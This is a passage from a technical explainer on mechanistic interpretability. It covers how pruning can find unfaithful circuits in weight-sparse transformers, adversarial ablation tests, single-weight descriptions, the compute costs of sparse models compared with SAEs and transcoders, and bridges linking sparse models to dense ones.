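Each node has its own learned values ℓ and r. To find starting values, the algorithm tries cutoffs a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between the node's lowest and highest activations. It averages the activations on each side of each cutoff and keeps the pair of averages that does the least damage. For example, if a node has activations of 0.1, 0.3, 2.8 and 3.2, the halfway cutoff gives starting values of 0.2 and 3.0. Training then gradually changes the node's response from its original activation to the step.

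Circuits for many tasks still worked after this change, although the results were noisy. Widening a model while holding its weight L0 fixed generally made its circuits easier to reduce to two values. Allowing more nonzero weights in a model of fixed size also helped, even though it makes circuits larger. Very sparse models may therefore use fewer connections partly by storing more information in the strength of each activation, which an edge count doesn't measure.

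A node that fails the test can still have a clear meaning, as the bracket-depth channel does with its three levels. Some attention keys also fail because they grow steadily through the text, which makes the head favour recent tokens.

### A circuit for a task the model doesn't do

Drori did the replication in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published it in February 2026. The models have two layers and were trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. In the three sparse models, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights are nonzero. OpenAI's main result mostly held up, since the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable.

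Drori then tested whether pruning could produce a circuit for a task the model doesn't do. The ordinary pronoun task uses prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach," which the model should continue with "he". In the nonsense version, the right continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability above about 95 percent. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

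The nonsense circuit probably contains some real computation. The model has to distinguish male from female names to choose pronouns, so pruning may only need to create the link from gender to the two odd words. But a pruned circuit's low loss doesn't prove that the full model performs the task.

Such circuits are possible because pruning can choose from so many sets of nodes. A model with 10,000 nodes has more than 10⁸⁷ possible sets of 30. Drori also cites earlier work in which similar searches of networks with random weights found subnetworks that did well on vision tasks.

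The nonsense circuit was three times as large as the real one, which Drori finds somewhat reassuring. As a control, researchers could prune each model on a nonsense version of every task and treat a circuit as evidence of a real mechanism only if it is much smaller than the nonsense circuit. A threefold difference on one task is not enough to tell how well this would separate real circuits from false ones.

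### Missing attention and changed roles

In the pronoun task, one attention head in the full model attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit uses the same head but contains none of its query or key nodes, so all tokens get the same score and the head attends to them equally. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so the average over the whole prompt mostly reflects the name.

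The circuit therefore omits the step in which the model finds the name. Mean ablation might not have prevented this, because fixing all of a head's query and key nodes at their averages also gives every token the same score.

OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit also contains a head that attends equally to every token. The evidence for equal attention is better in that circuit because the unpruned model fails on long lists, as we would expect if attention were equal.

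Drori also found nodes whose activations meant different things before and after pruning:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, pronoun task with two names | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, same task | Detects the gender of the first name | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
| Layer 1 MLP output, punctuation task | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Doesn't distinguish questions from statements |

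The first change may be fairly harmless, since the node's value is higher for male names than for female ones in both cases. The other two are serious, because anyone who labelled those nodes from the pruned circuit would be wrong about what they do in the model.

A node can change in this way even though pruning doesn't change its weights, because it loses inputs from the ablated nodes. Suppose one input adds 1 for a female first name and subtracts 1 for a male one, while a second input does the opposite. Their sum doesn't depend on gender. If pruning removes the second input, the node becomes a gender detector.

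### A pronoun rule that fails on new prompts

The clearest failure involves sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. For pruning, Drori used only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

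These rules give different pronouns when both names are male or both are female. With Leo and Samuel, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model (width 3,072) gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it must rely mainly on the first of the two names.

Drori ran pruning 100 times with different random starting points and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had evidently learned the wrong rule. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that behaved quite differently on these prompts.

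The full model may also use the wrong rule to some extent. Its average probabilities correspond to a lead for the right pronoun of roughly 2.1 nats on opposite-gender prompts, where the two rules give the same answer, and 1.45 nats on same-gender prompts, where they give different answers. If each rule adds a fixed amount to the lead, the right rule would contribute about 1.8 nats and the wrong one about 0.3. Pruning would then sometimes keep a minor part of the computation and discard the main part.

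Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would rule out this shortcut, but only because the researcher already knows about it. A less familiar task may have other shortcuts that nobody thinks to test for. Choosing the smallest circuit from many pruning runs could favor a shortcut over the real mechanism if the shortcut needs fewer nodes.

### The normalisation loophole

Pruning can also make a weak signal look strong. A final normalisation step divides the residual stream by its size before the model calculates its logits. Pruning makes the stream smaller, so the weak signal is divided by a smaller number.

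Suppose 20 nodes each write 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 2, and the residual stream has a size of 10. Normalisation divides by that size, so the signal becomes 0.2. A circuit with only two of those nodes writes a total of 0.2, but if the stream's size has fallen to 1, the signal after normalisation is still 0.2. The two nodes then appear to have the same effect as all 20. OpenAI's pruning procedure also fits a scale to the final logits, which could strengthen a weak signal in much the same way.

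To close the loophole, Drori ran the full model on each batch of text, recorded the numbers it divided by, and used the same numbers in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. On same-gender prompts in the two-name task, the circuits did better than before in the model of width 3,072 but worse in the model of width 1,024.

The mixed result may partly reflect luck in tuning. Drori searched for the best pruning settings once for each model and task, then used them for all 100 runs, so one unlucky choice could affect every run. Still, closing the loophole by freezing the normalisation doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit, though Drori thinks freezing it is right in principle.

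The loophole may also affect comparisons between sparse and dense models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined image-recognition transformers from which a pruning method had removed at least 70 percent of the weights, and froze the normalisation when measuring circuits for individual image classes. At equal fidelity, the circuits of four such models included a larger share of the model's nodes than the dense original's circuits did, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's models, which handle Python, have far fewer nonzero weights and are sparse for much of their training. But OpenAI's models also normalise the residual stream, so the sixteenfold comparison would be worth repeating with the normalisation frozen.

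### How much of this applies to OpenAI's circuits?

Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than OpenAI's mean ablation. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have had about 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name.

Someone who appears to be one of OpenAI's researchers replied to the post that they were surprised by this, because mean ablation had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments. Such disagreements are common. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways in which ablation experiments differ and uses three published circuits to show that faithfulness scores depend heavily on these details.

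The same commenter praised the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning, and asked what would happen in models trained without normalisation. Another commenter objected to the comparison with random networks, arguing that someone who searches through enough random pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but can still learn what a screw is for by looking at it. This commenter thought the random-network result was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large untrained networks contain small parts that can learn a task well. Someone pointed out in reply that those parts still need training, whereas the searches that Drori cites found parts that worked with their random weights. The commenter accepted the correction.

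The objection has some force for OpenAI's circuits. A search that can find false circuits may also find true ones, and some of OpenAI's have passed tests that don't depend on pruning. The bracket circuit, for example, correctly predicted the unpruned model's mistakes. For most of the twenty tasks, however, Gao and colleagues report only circuit sizes and pruning-based tests, so the objection is stronger for those circuits.

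Drori blames the pruning algorithm and says that the results are weak evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. But the main evidence for that training comes from comparing pruned circuits. A flawed search could make the circuits of both models too small, and fixing it could raise or lower the ratio of 16. Drori therefore proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

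Finding such a measure is difficult. Drori ranked all nodes by how much the task loss rises when each one is ablated, then counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had dense activations with no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects they work like constant offsets, keeping the rest of the model in its normal range. If so, a circuit could omit them and still explain how the model chooses its answer.

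The same worry applies to circuits in dense models, though perhaps less to transcoder attribution graphs. Drori expects those graphs to be more faithful because their pruning method doesn't directly optimise the task loss, but did not test this.

### Letting an adversary choose the ablations

The most detailed proposal in the discussion came from a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple components and identifies the few needed for each input. The researcher's group had seen similar failures when pruning its own graphs. In a very large graph, a search can get almost any answer from very few nodes by choosing ablations whose effects cancel in the right way. The researcher suspected that some recent work on neuron circuits had the same problem, but had not checked.

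Suppose node A adds 3 to the right answer's logit and node B subtracts 3. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so a search that ablates everything outside the circuit can discard both. Ablating only A lowers the logit by 3, which shows that A matters.

The proposed solution is to add an adversary. After the search has chosen which nodes to keep, the adversary uses gradient ascent to find which of the other nodes to ablate, and which to leave on, to raise the loss as much as possible. The circuit passes only if it gives the right answer whichever of those nodes are ablated.

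According to the researcher, this also removes the need to freeze the normalisation, because the adversary can leave enough nodes on to bring the residual stream back to roughly its usual size. A circuit that relied on a smaller stream will then fail.

An adversary without limits can make even faithful circuits fail. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each randomly raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.01 nats on a given prompt. Normally their effects roughly cancel. If the adversary could choose nodes separately for each prompt, it would leave on only the 500 or so that lower the lead, reducing it by about 5 nats. The researcher's group therefore makes the adversary use the same choice of nodes for a whole batch of prompts. A node that lowers the lead on one prompt is likely to raise it on another, so the effects mostly average out.

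The idea grew out of earlier work on decomposing weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) discussed the problem with simpler ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) then used an adversary to decompose a dense four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method requires every set of components that includes the important ones to reproduce the model's output. There are far too many sets to test, so training uses a mixture of random and adversarially chosen ablations.

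In a post announcing the work, the researchers write that the adversary seemed important for identifying which components matter. They think this casts some doubt on the circuits that most other methods find. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Drori used an adversary, so it is unclear how much larger the circuits of weight-sparse models would have to be to pass an adversarial test.

### Explaining one weight at a time

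Another way to avoid these loopholes is to leave the model almost intact, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do in their July 2026 study of single weights. They remove a weight, then select the text positions that account for 90 percent of the total change in the model's predictions. They give these positions, with up to eight tokens of context on either side, to the language model Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini writes 100 candidate Python functions that return true at some positions and false at others, and the best-scoring one becomes the weight's description.

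The scoring uses two checks. Let L₀ be the full model's loss and L₁ its loss without the weight. Let L(true) be the loss when the weight works only where the function is true, and L(false) the loss when it works only where the function is false:

recovery = 1 − (L(true) − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L(false) − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the pass mark of 0.75.

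The function may be true at no more than half of all positions. Without this limit, a function that is true everywhere would get a perfect score while explaining nothing. A function that picks 40 percent of positions at random has an expected recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, so its score is about 0.4. With the limit, random functions should score no more than about 0.5.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied the method to samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models and tested the descriptions in three increasingly strict ways:

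| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample of text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weight-sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, weight-sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

To pass the strictest test, a weight needed an average score of at least 0.75 that was also reliably above chance. The abstract of the study's conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher figures of 17 to 35 percent for the sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for the dense ones. These figures match the results on one new sample.

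The sparse models do better in every column, but the size of their lead depends on the test. Between the two models that Drori trained, the ratio is 1.6 on the original text, 1.9 on one new sample and 6.4 on ten. The strictest test particularly penalizes weights with small effects, whose scores are noisy, and dense models have many such weights. In the sparse models, about 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between weights, compared with 47 percent in Pythia-70M.

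The sparse models also have more weights with large effects. Among weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001, roughly a quarter passed the strictest test in the sparse models, while the dense models had hardly any such weights. But larger effects don't explain the whole advantage, because the sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

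Pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, and stronger language models wrote more descriptions that passed. The sparse models still had higher pass rates with all four language models tested, so the ranking is more informative than the absolute percentages.

The weights can also reveal functions that a neuron's activation conceals. One neuron in the sparse story model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "said". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 most influential of its 86 nonzero input weights and sorted them into five groups:

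| What the weights respond to | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Verbs of speech, which activate the neuron | 6 |
| Verbs of thinking, which suppress it | 3 |
| "would" and "could", which suppress it | 1 |
| Commas and full stops | 7 |
| Other specific words or patterns | 3 |

Not all of these descriptions passed the test, and the other 66 weights had effects too small to analyse. But the example helps explain Drori's changed roles. If pruning removed the inputs that respond to verbs of thinking, the neuron could start to respond to those verbs as well, even though its remaining weights were unchanged.

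Some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that the method can't express. For example, a short Python function can check for particular words but can't easily determine whether a phrase refers to a person. Removing one weight at a time can also make two weights look unimportant when either can compensate for the loss of the other. An adversary that can remove several weights together would detect this.

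## What each method costs in compute and capability

Weight-sparse models have readable weights, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. SAEs and transcoders do not change the dense model's capability, but researchers must train the dictionary, and they miss whatever it fails to capture.

### The frontier between loss and circuit size

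Gao and colleagues plot their weight-sparse models by pretraining loss and average circuit size, where lower is better for both. The best models form a frontier, where no other model has both a lower loss and smaller circuits. Zeroing more weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but raises its loss, which moves it along the frontier. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shifts the frontier so that both measures improve.

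The loss falls because the wider model can do everything the narrower one can and has more places to put its nonzero weights. The positions of these weights also store information, about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight when 0.4 million positions are chosen from 400 million. Doubling the width quadruples the number of available positions, which adds 2 bits per nonzero weight. The circuits shrink because the wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons and channels, so each has fewer.

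Widening a weight-sparse model increases its compute per token even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same, because the hardware multiplies by the zeros too. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the compute per token. The models in the main scaling experiment differ about 250-fold in total weights and by roughly the same factor in compute per token. The wider models do better on both axes, but they use far more compute, which neither axis measures.

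Sparse activations also require extra width. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a power law relating width, activation sparsity and loss, and concluded that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme activation sparsity.

### Beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Adding nonzero weights lowers the loss but enlarges the circuits unless the model also gets wider. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 100 million nonzero weights has 100 billion weights. During training, the hardware stores every weight, including the zeros, along with its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, this takes 1.6 terabytes, of which 1.6 gigabytes are for the nonzero weights.

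Gao and colleagues suggest that concepts in the harder tasks might stop being spread over several nodes if weight-sparse models were wider, closer to the size of SAE dictionaries, which can have millions of features. An 8-layer transformer with a width of 1 million would have about 96 trillion weights.

### Why the zeros save so little time

If 1 in 1,000 of the 400 million weights in OpenAI's usual 8-layer model is nonzero, only 400,000 weights affect the output, but the hardware still multiplies by all 400 million.

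A rough calculation shows how this can lead to a factor of 100 to 1,000. If each nonzero weight were as useful as one weight in a dense model, a dense model with 0.4 million weights would be equally capable and need a thousandth of the compute per token. If each were as useful as ten, the equivalent dense model would have 4 million weights, and the factor would be 100.

GPUs can't easily skip the zero weights in a weight-sparse transformer. An Nvidia H100 does most of its arithmetic in Tensor Cores, which multiply solid blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations per second. They could save time by skipping blocks that contain only zeros, but weight-sparse training leaves the nonzero weights scattered. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights on average and almost always contains at least one.

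The chip's ordinary cores can skip individual zeros, but they manage only about 60 TFLOPs. At these peak speeds, the most that skipping zeros could gain is:

| Nonzero weights | Reduction in multiplications | Speed compared with Tensor Cores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 times | 0.6 times |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | 6 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | 61 times |

The real gains are smaller, partly because fetching scattered numbers from memory is inefficient. By this calculation, the ordinary cores should be faster once fewer than about 1 in 16 weights are nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found them faster only below 1 in 100. They also tried a regular pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Tensor Cores can use this pattern to run up to twice as fast, but the measured gain was generally smaller.

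For each weight matrix, a training step needs three large multiplications: one to compute the layer's output, one to pass the gradient back to the previous layer, and one to compute the gradient of the weights. The first two use the sparse weights and could skip the zeros. The third multiplies two dense matrices and has to cover the zero weights too, because any of them might become nonzero after the update. Even if the first two took no time, the three together would be only about three times as fast.

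Gao and colleagues think that software could estimate which weights will be kept after each update, or spread that choice over many steps. The optimiser's running averages are harder to shrink. Training got noticeably worse when the researchers kept only the most important of them.

Gradually moving from dense to sparse weights also takes a lot of compute. If the share of nonzero weights falls linearly from 100 percent to almost zero over the first half of training, it averages about 25 percent over the whole run. Even software that skipped every zero weight would therefore do about a quarter of the dense model's multiplications. Some faster schedules reached a similar final loss, so this compute may be relatively easy to reduce.

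The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times applies to current methods, and better software could lower it. Gao and colleagues did not rebuild their code around software for sparse computation because they wanted to keep experimenting quickly. Running a finished model should be easier to speed up than training one, because it requires no gradients or running averages.

Some of this disadvantage is probably permanent, because even a chip designed for scattered zeros would need extra space for the wiring that brings each weight to the right arithmetic unit. Gao and colleagues conclude that such weight-sparse models can never use hardware as efficiently as dense ones. They are also interested in combining weight sparsity with a mixture of experts, partly because using only some of the weights on each token might allow more nonzero weights without more superposition.

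Other researchers are working on sparse computation to reduce the compute that language models need. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) introduced a storage format and GPU programs for scattered zeros in MLP layers. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studied models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text. At the best level of sparsity, its sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer training operations.

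This result need not conflict with OpenAI's estimate, because the two concern different goals. *When Data Is Scarce* uses the level of sparsity that makes the best use of compute, while OpenAI gets small circuits by zeroing far more weights than is efficient. Counting operations can also overstate the saving on a GPU that can't skip the zeros. The result suggests that sparse weights aren't inherently wasteful, but it doesn't show that efficient sparse models have readable circuits.

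### How far away is GPT-3?

In a post about the work, Gao and colleagues say their main aim is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. They also hope to learn from its circuits what to look for in frontier models, which they don't expect to train this way.

Leo Gao of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that the company's new weight-sparse model was at most as capable as GPT-1, from 2018, according to t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*. Nobody had tested the two against each other, and any comparison would be rough because OpenAI trained its sparse models on Python and GPT-1 on books.

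Training a weight-sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3, if the ratio between sparse and dense models stayed the same as in much smaller models. The ratio could be quite different at GPT-3's scale. Newer training methods reach GPT-3's capability with less compute, which would lower the estimate if they work with sparse weights.

No larger weight-sparse language model trained for interpretability appears to have been published by December 2026. The 2026 conference abstract of the paper by Gao and colleagues still gives tens of millions of nonzero weights as the limit. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes the same limit and the same need for much more compute. The follow-up studies of single weights and unfaithful circuits used OpenAI's released models or trained smaller ones.

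### The cost of training a dictionary

The dense model doesn't need retraining, and training an SAE or transcoder on a single layer of a small model takes little compute. Most of the one-layer transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained took about three hours each on one Nvidia H200 GPU. Training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 GPU-hours. Finding good settings can take more compute than the final training. Shabalin and Piotrowski's runs and searches on just one layer of the same model took about 300 GPU-hours.

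Large dictionaries take much more compute to train. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. For the GPT-4 SAEs, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. If compute per token is proportional to n, total compute grows roughly as n^1.65, so ten times as many features take about 45 times as much compute.

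More capable dense models also need bigger dictionaries. With the number of active features fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. The trend fitted better when the researchers assumed that some error would remain however many features they added, so a bigger dictionary may never eliminate the error.

Cross-layer transcoders have more weights than per-layer transcoders because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. A model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 sets of output vectors instead of L. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open-source training library, gives the example of Llama-3.2-1B, whose 16 layers require 136 sets. With a width of 2,048 and 65,536 features per layer, the transcoder has about 20 billion weights, roughly 16 times as many as the model itself. Training it on 300 million tokens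 took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in cross-layer transcoders, where the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. Compute grows at the same rate if the software processes every feature. The researchers used programs that skip inactive features, based on earlier ones by Leo Gao, so that compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. These programs can avoid much of the problem with scattered zeros, because the hardware can skip a whole output vector when a feature is inactive. They don't reduce the number of weights to store, so the researchers had to split the transcoders over many devices. To save training time, the researchers also started from single-layer transcoders they had already trained.

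Google DeepMind (2025) released SAEs and single-layer transcoders for every Gemma 3 model, up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, although it announced a full set of tools for every model. Anthropic has trained a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that training one can take a lot of compute, but argue that it is worthwhile because the same transcoder can be used for many circuits. They also say that per-layer transcoders, or the model's own MLP neurons, can give useful results.

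### The cost of replacing real activations

The dense model keeps its full capability as long as researchers only observe it. To measure what the dictionary misses, they replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and check how much the model's predictions get worse.

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions makes the model worse, but how much worse it appears depends on the measure. One common score compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. By this score, the GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, but the resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

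An SAE can recover a high percentage of the loss and still undo the gains from most of a model's pretraining compute, because recovery is measured against a model ruined by zeroing its residual stream. If the original loss is 2 nats and zeroing raises it to 12, an SAE that recovers 98.2 percent of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is small compared with 10, but loss falls so slowly with more compute that the last 0.18 nats of improvement can take most of the training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore prefer the comparison with pretraining compute.

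Replacing the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE's reconstruction reduced the model's performance as much as a tenfold cut in training compute would. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones. These figures don't show that SAEs lose less performance for the same amount of explanation, because the SAE left the rest of GPT-4 dense and unexplained, while the weight-sparse figure covers the whole model.

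The damage also depends on which activations the reconstruction replaces. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised prediction loss more than those on attention or MLP outputs, although they left similar shares of variance unexplained. Marks and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed error terms from their circuits.

Replacing many layers at once can raise the loss much more. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) replaced all the MLPs with transcoders in a 410-million-parameter model for predicting cell types, and the validation loss rose from 2.48 to 4.63. Removing the MLPs altogether raised it to 12.67, so the transcoders avoided 79 percent of that increase. If the losses are in nats, the model's typical probability for the right token still fell by a factor of about 8.6.

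These transcoders were small, with 8,192 features per layer and 60 million training tokens. The best transcoders can do better, but Anthropic's replacement for its 18-layer model matched the original on only half of the harder tokens. In *CLT-Forge*, the cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explained about 70 to 80 percent of the variance.

### A weaker model or an unexplained remainder

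Researchers can inspect every nonzero weight in a weight-sparse model without understanding the model. OpenAI says that large parts of its sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted, even though the models are much smaller than frontier ones.

The main disadvantage of weight-sparse transformers is that researchers can't study behaviours these models don't have. A small model trained on Python code can show how a transformer closes a string, but not how it refuses a request for malware or recalls the capital of Texas. Researchers have at least partly traced such behaviours in dense production models. A weight-sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would allow many more comparisons, but it would still lack some behaviours of frontier models.

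A dense model studied with SAEs or transcoders still has the behaviour of interest, but a key step in producing it may be in the error terms, as with the malware request in scrambled capitals. This loss is harder to judge in advance than a loss of capability. Researchers can test which tasks a weight-sparse model fails, but they can't tell from the share of unexplained variance which computations their dictionary has missed.

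Researchers train a dictionary once per dense model, and it adds no compute when the model runs unless someone runs the dictionary alongside it. A weight-sparse model takes more compute than a dense one every time it runs. This may be acceptable for a small model meant only for research, but even the lower estimate of 100 times the compute would be prohibitive for a model that serves millions of users.

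## Bridges between a weight-sparse model and a dense one

A weight-sparse model that is too expensive to deploy would still be useful if its circuits explained a dense model in use. Gao and colleagues tried to make this possible by training a weight-sparse model to match a dense one layer by layer, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. In two experiments, they changed one channel of a sparse model and applied the translated change to the dense model, whose predictions moved in the expected direction. This is much weaker than showing that both models reach their answers in the same way, and the most detailed comparison of dense and sparse circuits, by Sheng and Fu, doesn't settle that question either.

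### Training a sparse model to match a dense one

The dense model is already trained, and its weights stay fixed. The sparse model has the same number of layers, with a bridge before every attention and MLP sublayer. Each bridge has an encoder f, which turns the dense model's residual stream into an estimate of the sparse model's, and a decoder g, which does the reverse.

The sparse model learns to predict the next token as usual, but training adds three more losses. Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the residual streams of the dense and sparse models before sublayer i. One loss penalises activations that don't match after translation:

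sum over i of NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target, so sublayers with large activations don't dominate.

The other two losses use hybrids of the two models. In one hybrid, the dense model processes the text up to sublayer i, the encoder translates the result, and the sparse model finishes. In the other, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes:

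sum over i of KL(y, prediction of the sparse sublayers from i onwards, given fᵢ(dᵢ))

sum over i of KL(y, prediction of the dense sublayers from i onwards, given gᵢ(sᵢ))

Here y is the dense model's own prediction, and KL measures how far the hybrid's probabilities are from it.

The hybrids matter because a bridge can match activations closely and still lose important information. Suppose the type of quotation mark accounts for 1 percent of the variance in the dense model's residual stream, and a decoder drops it. The matching error is only 0.01. But if the dense model gives the right closing quote a probability of 90 percent and the hybrid gives each of two options 50 percent, the KL loss is 0.37 nats. This loss pushes the bridge to preserve the information that later sublayers use.

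### Why the hybrids switch only once

Gao and colleagues would ideally train on every possible mixture of sparse and dense sublayers. A four-layer model has eight sublayers and therefore 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, while GPT-2 Small has 24 sublayers and almost 17 million. They therefore use only hybrids that switch once from one model to the other, which they describe as a first-order approximation. With eight sublayers, there are 16 such hybrids, one for each bridge in each direction.

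Even these take a lot of compute. Running all of them on a batch of text would add 36 sublayer computations in each model, equal to four and a half full passes. If each model had 24 sublayers, it would add twelve and a half passes.

Single switches also don't test whether a sparse sublayer can replace its dense counterpart within the dense model, which would be useful for judging whether the models work alike. That test takes two switches, one into the sparse model and one back. The matching loss encourages the replacement to work because it makes the activations agree on both sides of the sublayer. But errors from the two bridges could add up, and Gao and colleagues report no results for this test.

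### A sparse autoencoder with its own connections

A bridge's encoder and decoder together form a kind of SAE, whose features are the sparse model's residual channels.

An ordinary SAE can use any features that reconstruct the activations well. A bridge's features must also be values that the sparse model can compute from its earlier activations through a small number of weights. This provides sparse connections from one layer's features to the next, which a stack of ordinary SAEs lacks. Farnik and colleagues get a similar result around a single MLP by penalising the connections between two SAEs. A bridged model also has sparse weights in its attention layers, which transcoders leave unchanged.

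The sparse model's features may be much less sparse than an SAE's. *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, released on Hugging Face, is a two-layer sparse model of simple stories, with 1 in 64 weights nonzero and bridges to a dense model that Drori trained. The dense model has a width of 128 and the sparse model a width of 1,024, so there are eight features for every dense channel. The encoder keeps a quarter of the features active, so 256 active features describe a vector of only 128 numbers. Almost any 256 features could do that accurately, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are meaningful. Most of the pressure towards readable features has to come from the sparse weights. The model's page reports no experiments with the bridges.

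Bridges also share a weakness with transcoders. Two sublayers can turn the same inputs into the same outputs by different steps, so matching the models' activations before every sublayer limits how far their computations can diverge but doesn't rule out differences inside a sublayer.

### Steering the dense model through a bridge

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues pruned a bridged sparse model on one of their Python tasks and hand-picked a node that seemed important when ablated and seemed to represent a recognisable feature. They then changed the node from its value on the actual prompt to its value on the paired prompt with the other answer, and translated the difference for the dense model.

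At each token t, the change to the dense model's activations is

strength × (a′ₜ − aₜ) × r × g

where aₜ is the channel's value on the actual prompt, a′ₜ is its value on the paired prompt, and g is the decoder's vector for that channel. The strength runs from 0, for no steering, to 1, for the full difference. The factor r is needed because the bridges translate the residual stream before normalisation, while the steering takes place after it, where the activations of both models have a standard size.

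For example, suppose the quote-type channel is 3 at an opening double quote, −3 at an opening single quote and 0 everywhere else. Full steering from double to single then adds −6 × r × g at the opening quote and nothing at the other tokens. Any change to a given sparse channel moves the dense model's activations along the same direction, as steering with a single SAE feature does.

Both tests used the same four-layer dense model, but each had its own four-layer sparse model:

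| | Closing a string | Ending a line |
|---|---|---|
| Actual prompt | A double-quoted string | Code ending in `return True` |
| Steered towards | A single-quoted string | `while True` |
| Sparse channel | Type of quotation mark | Strongly negative on lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except` |
| Where the steering acts | Input to the last attention layer | Input to the last MLP |
| Effect on the dense model | Steep rise in the probability of a single quote | Less steep rise in the probability of a colon |

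Gao and colleagues describe both edits as at least partly successful. The string result suggests that the dense model stores the quote's type at the opening quotation mark, as OpenAI's nine-edge circuit does.

The colon result may be weaker because the steering changes only one sublayer's input and leaves the residual stream itself unchanged. To close a string, the dense model has to move the quote's type from the opening quote to the end of the prompt. If it does this mainly in the last attention layer, steering that layer's input should have a large effect. In the colon task, earlier layers may have already encoded at the last token that the line needs a colon. That signal could reach the logits directly through the residual stream, even when steering changes the last MLP's input.

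### What two steered channels can show

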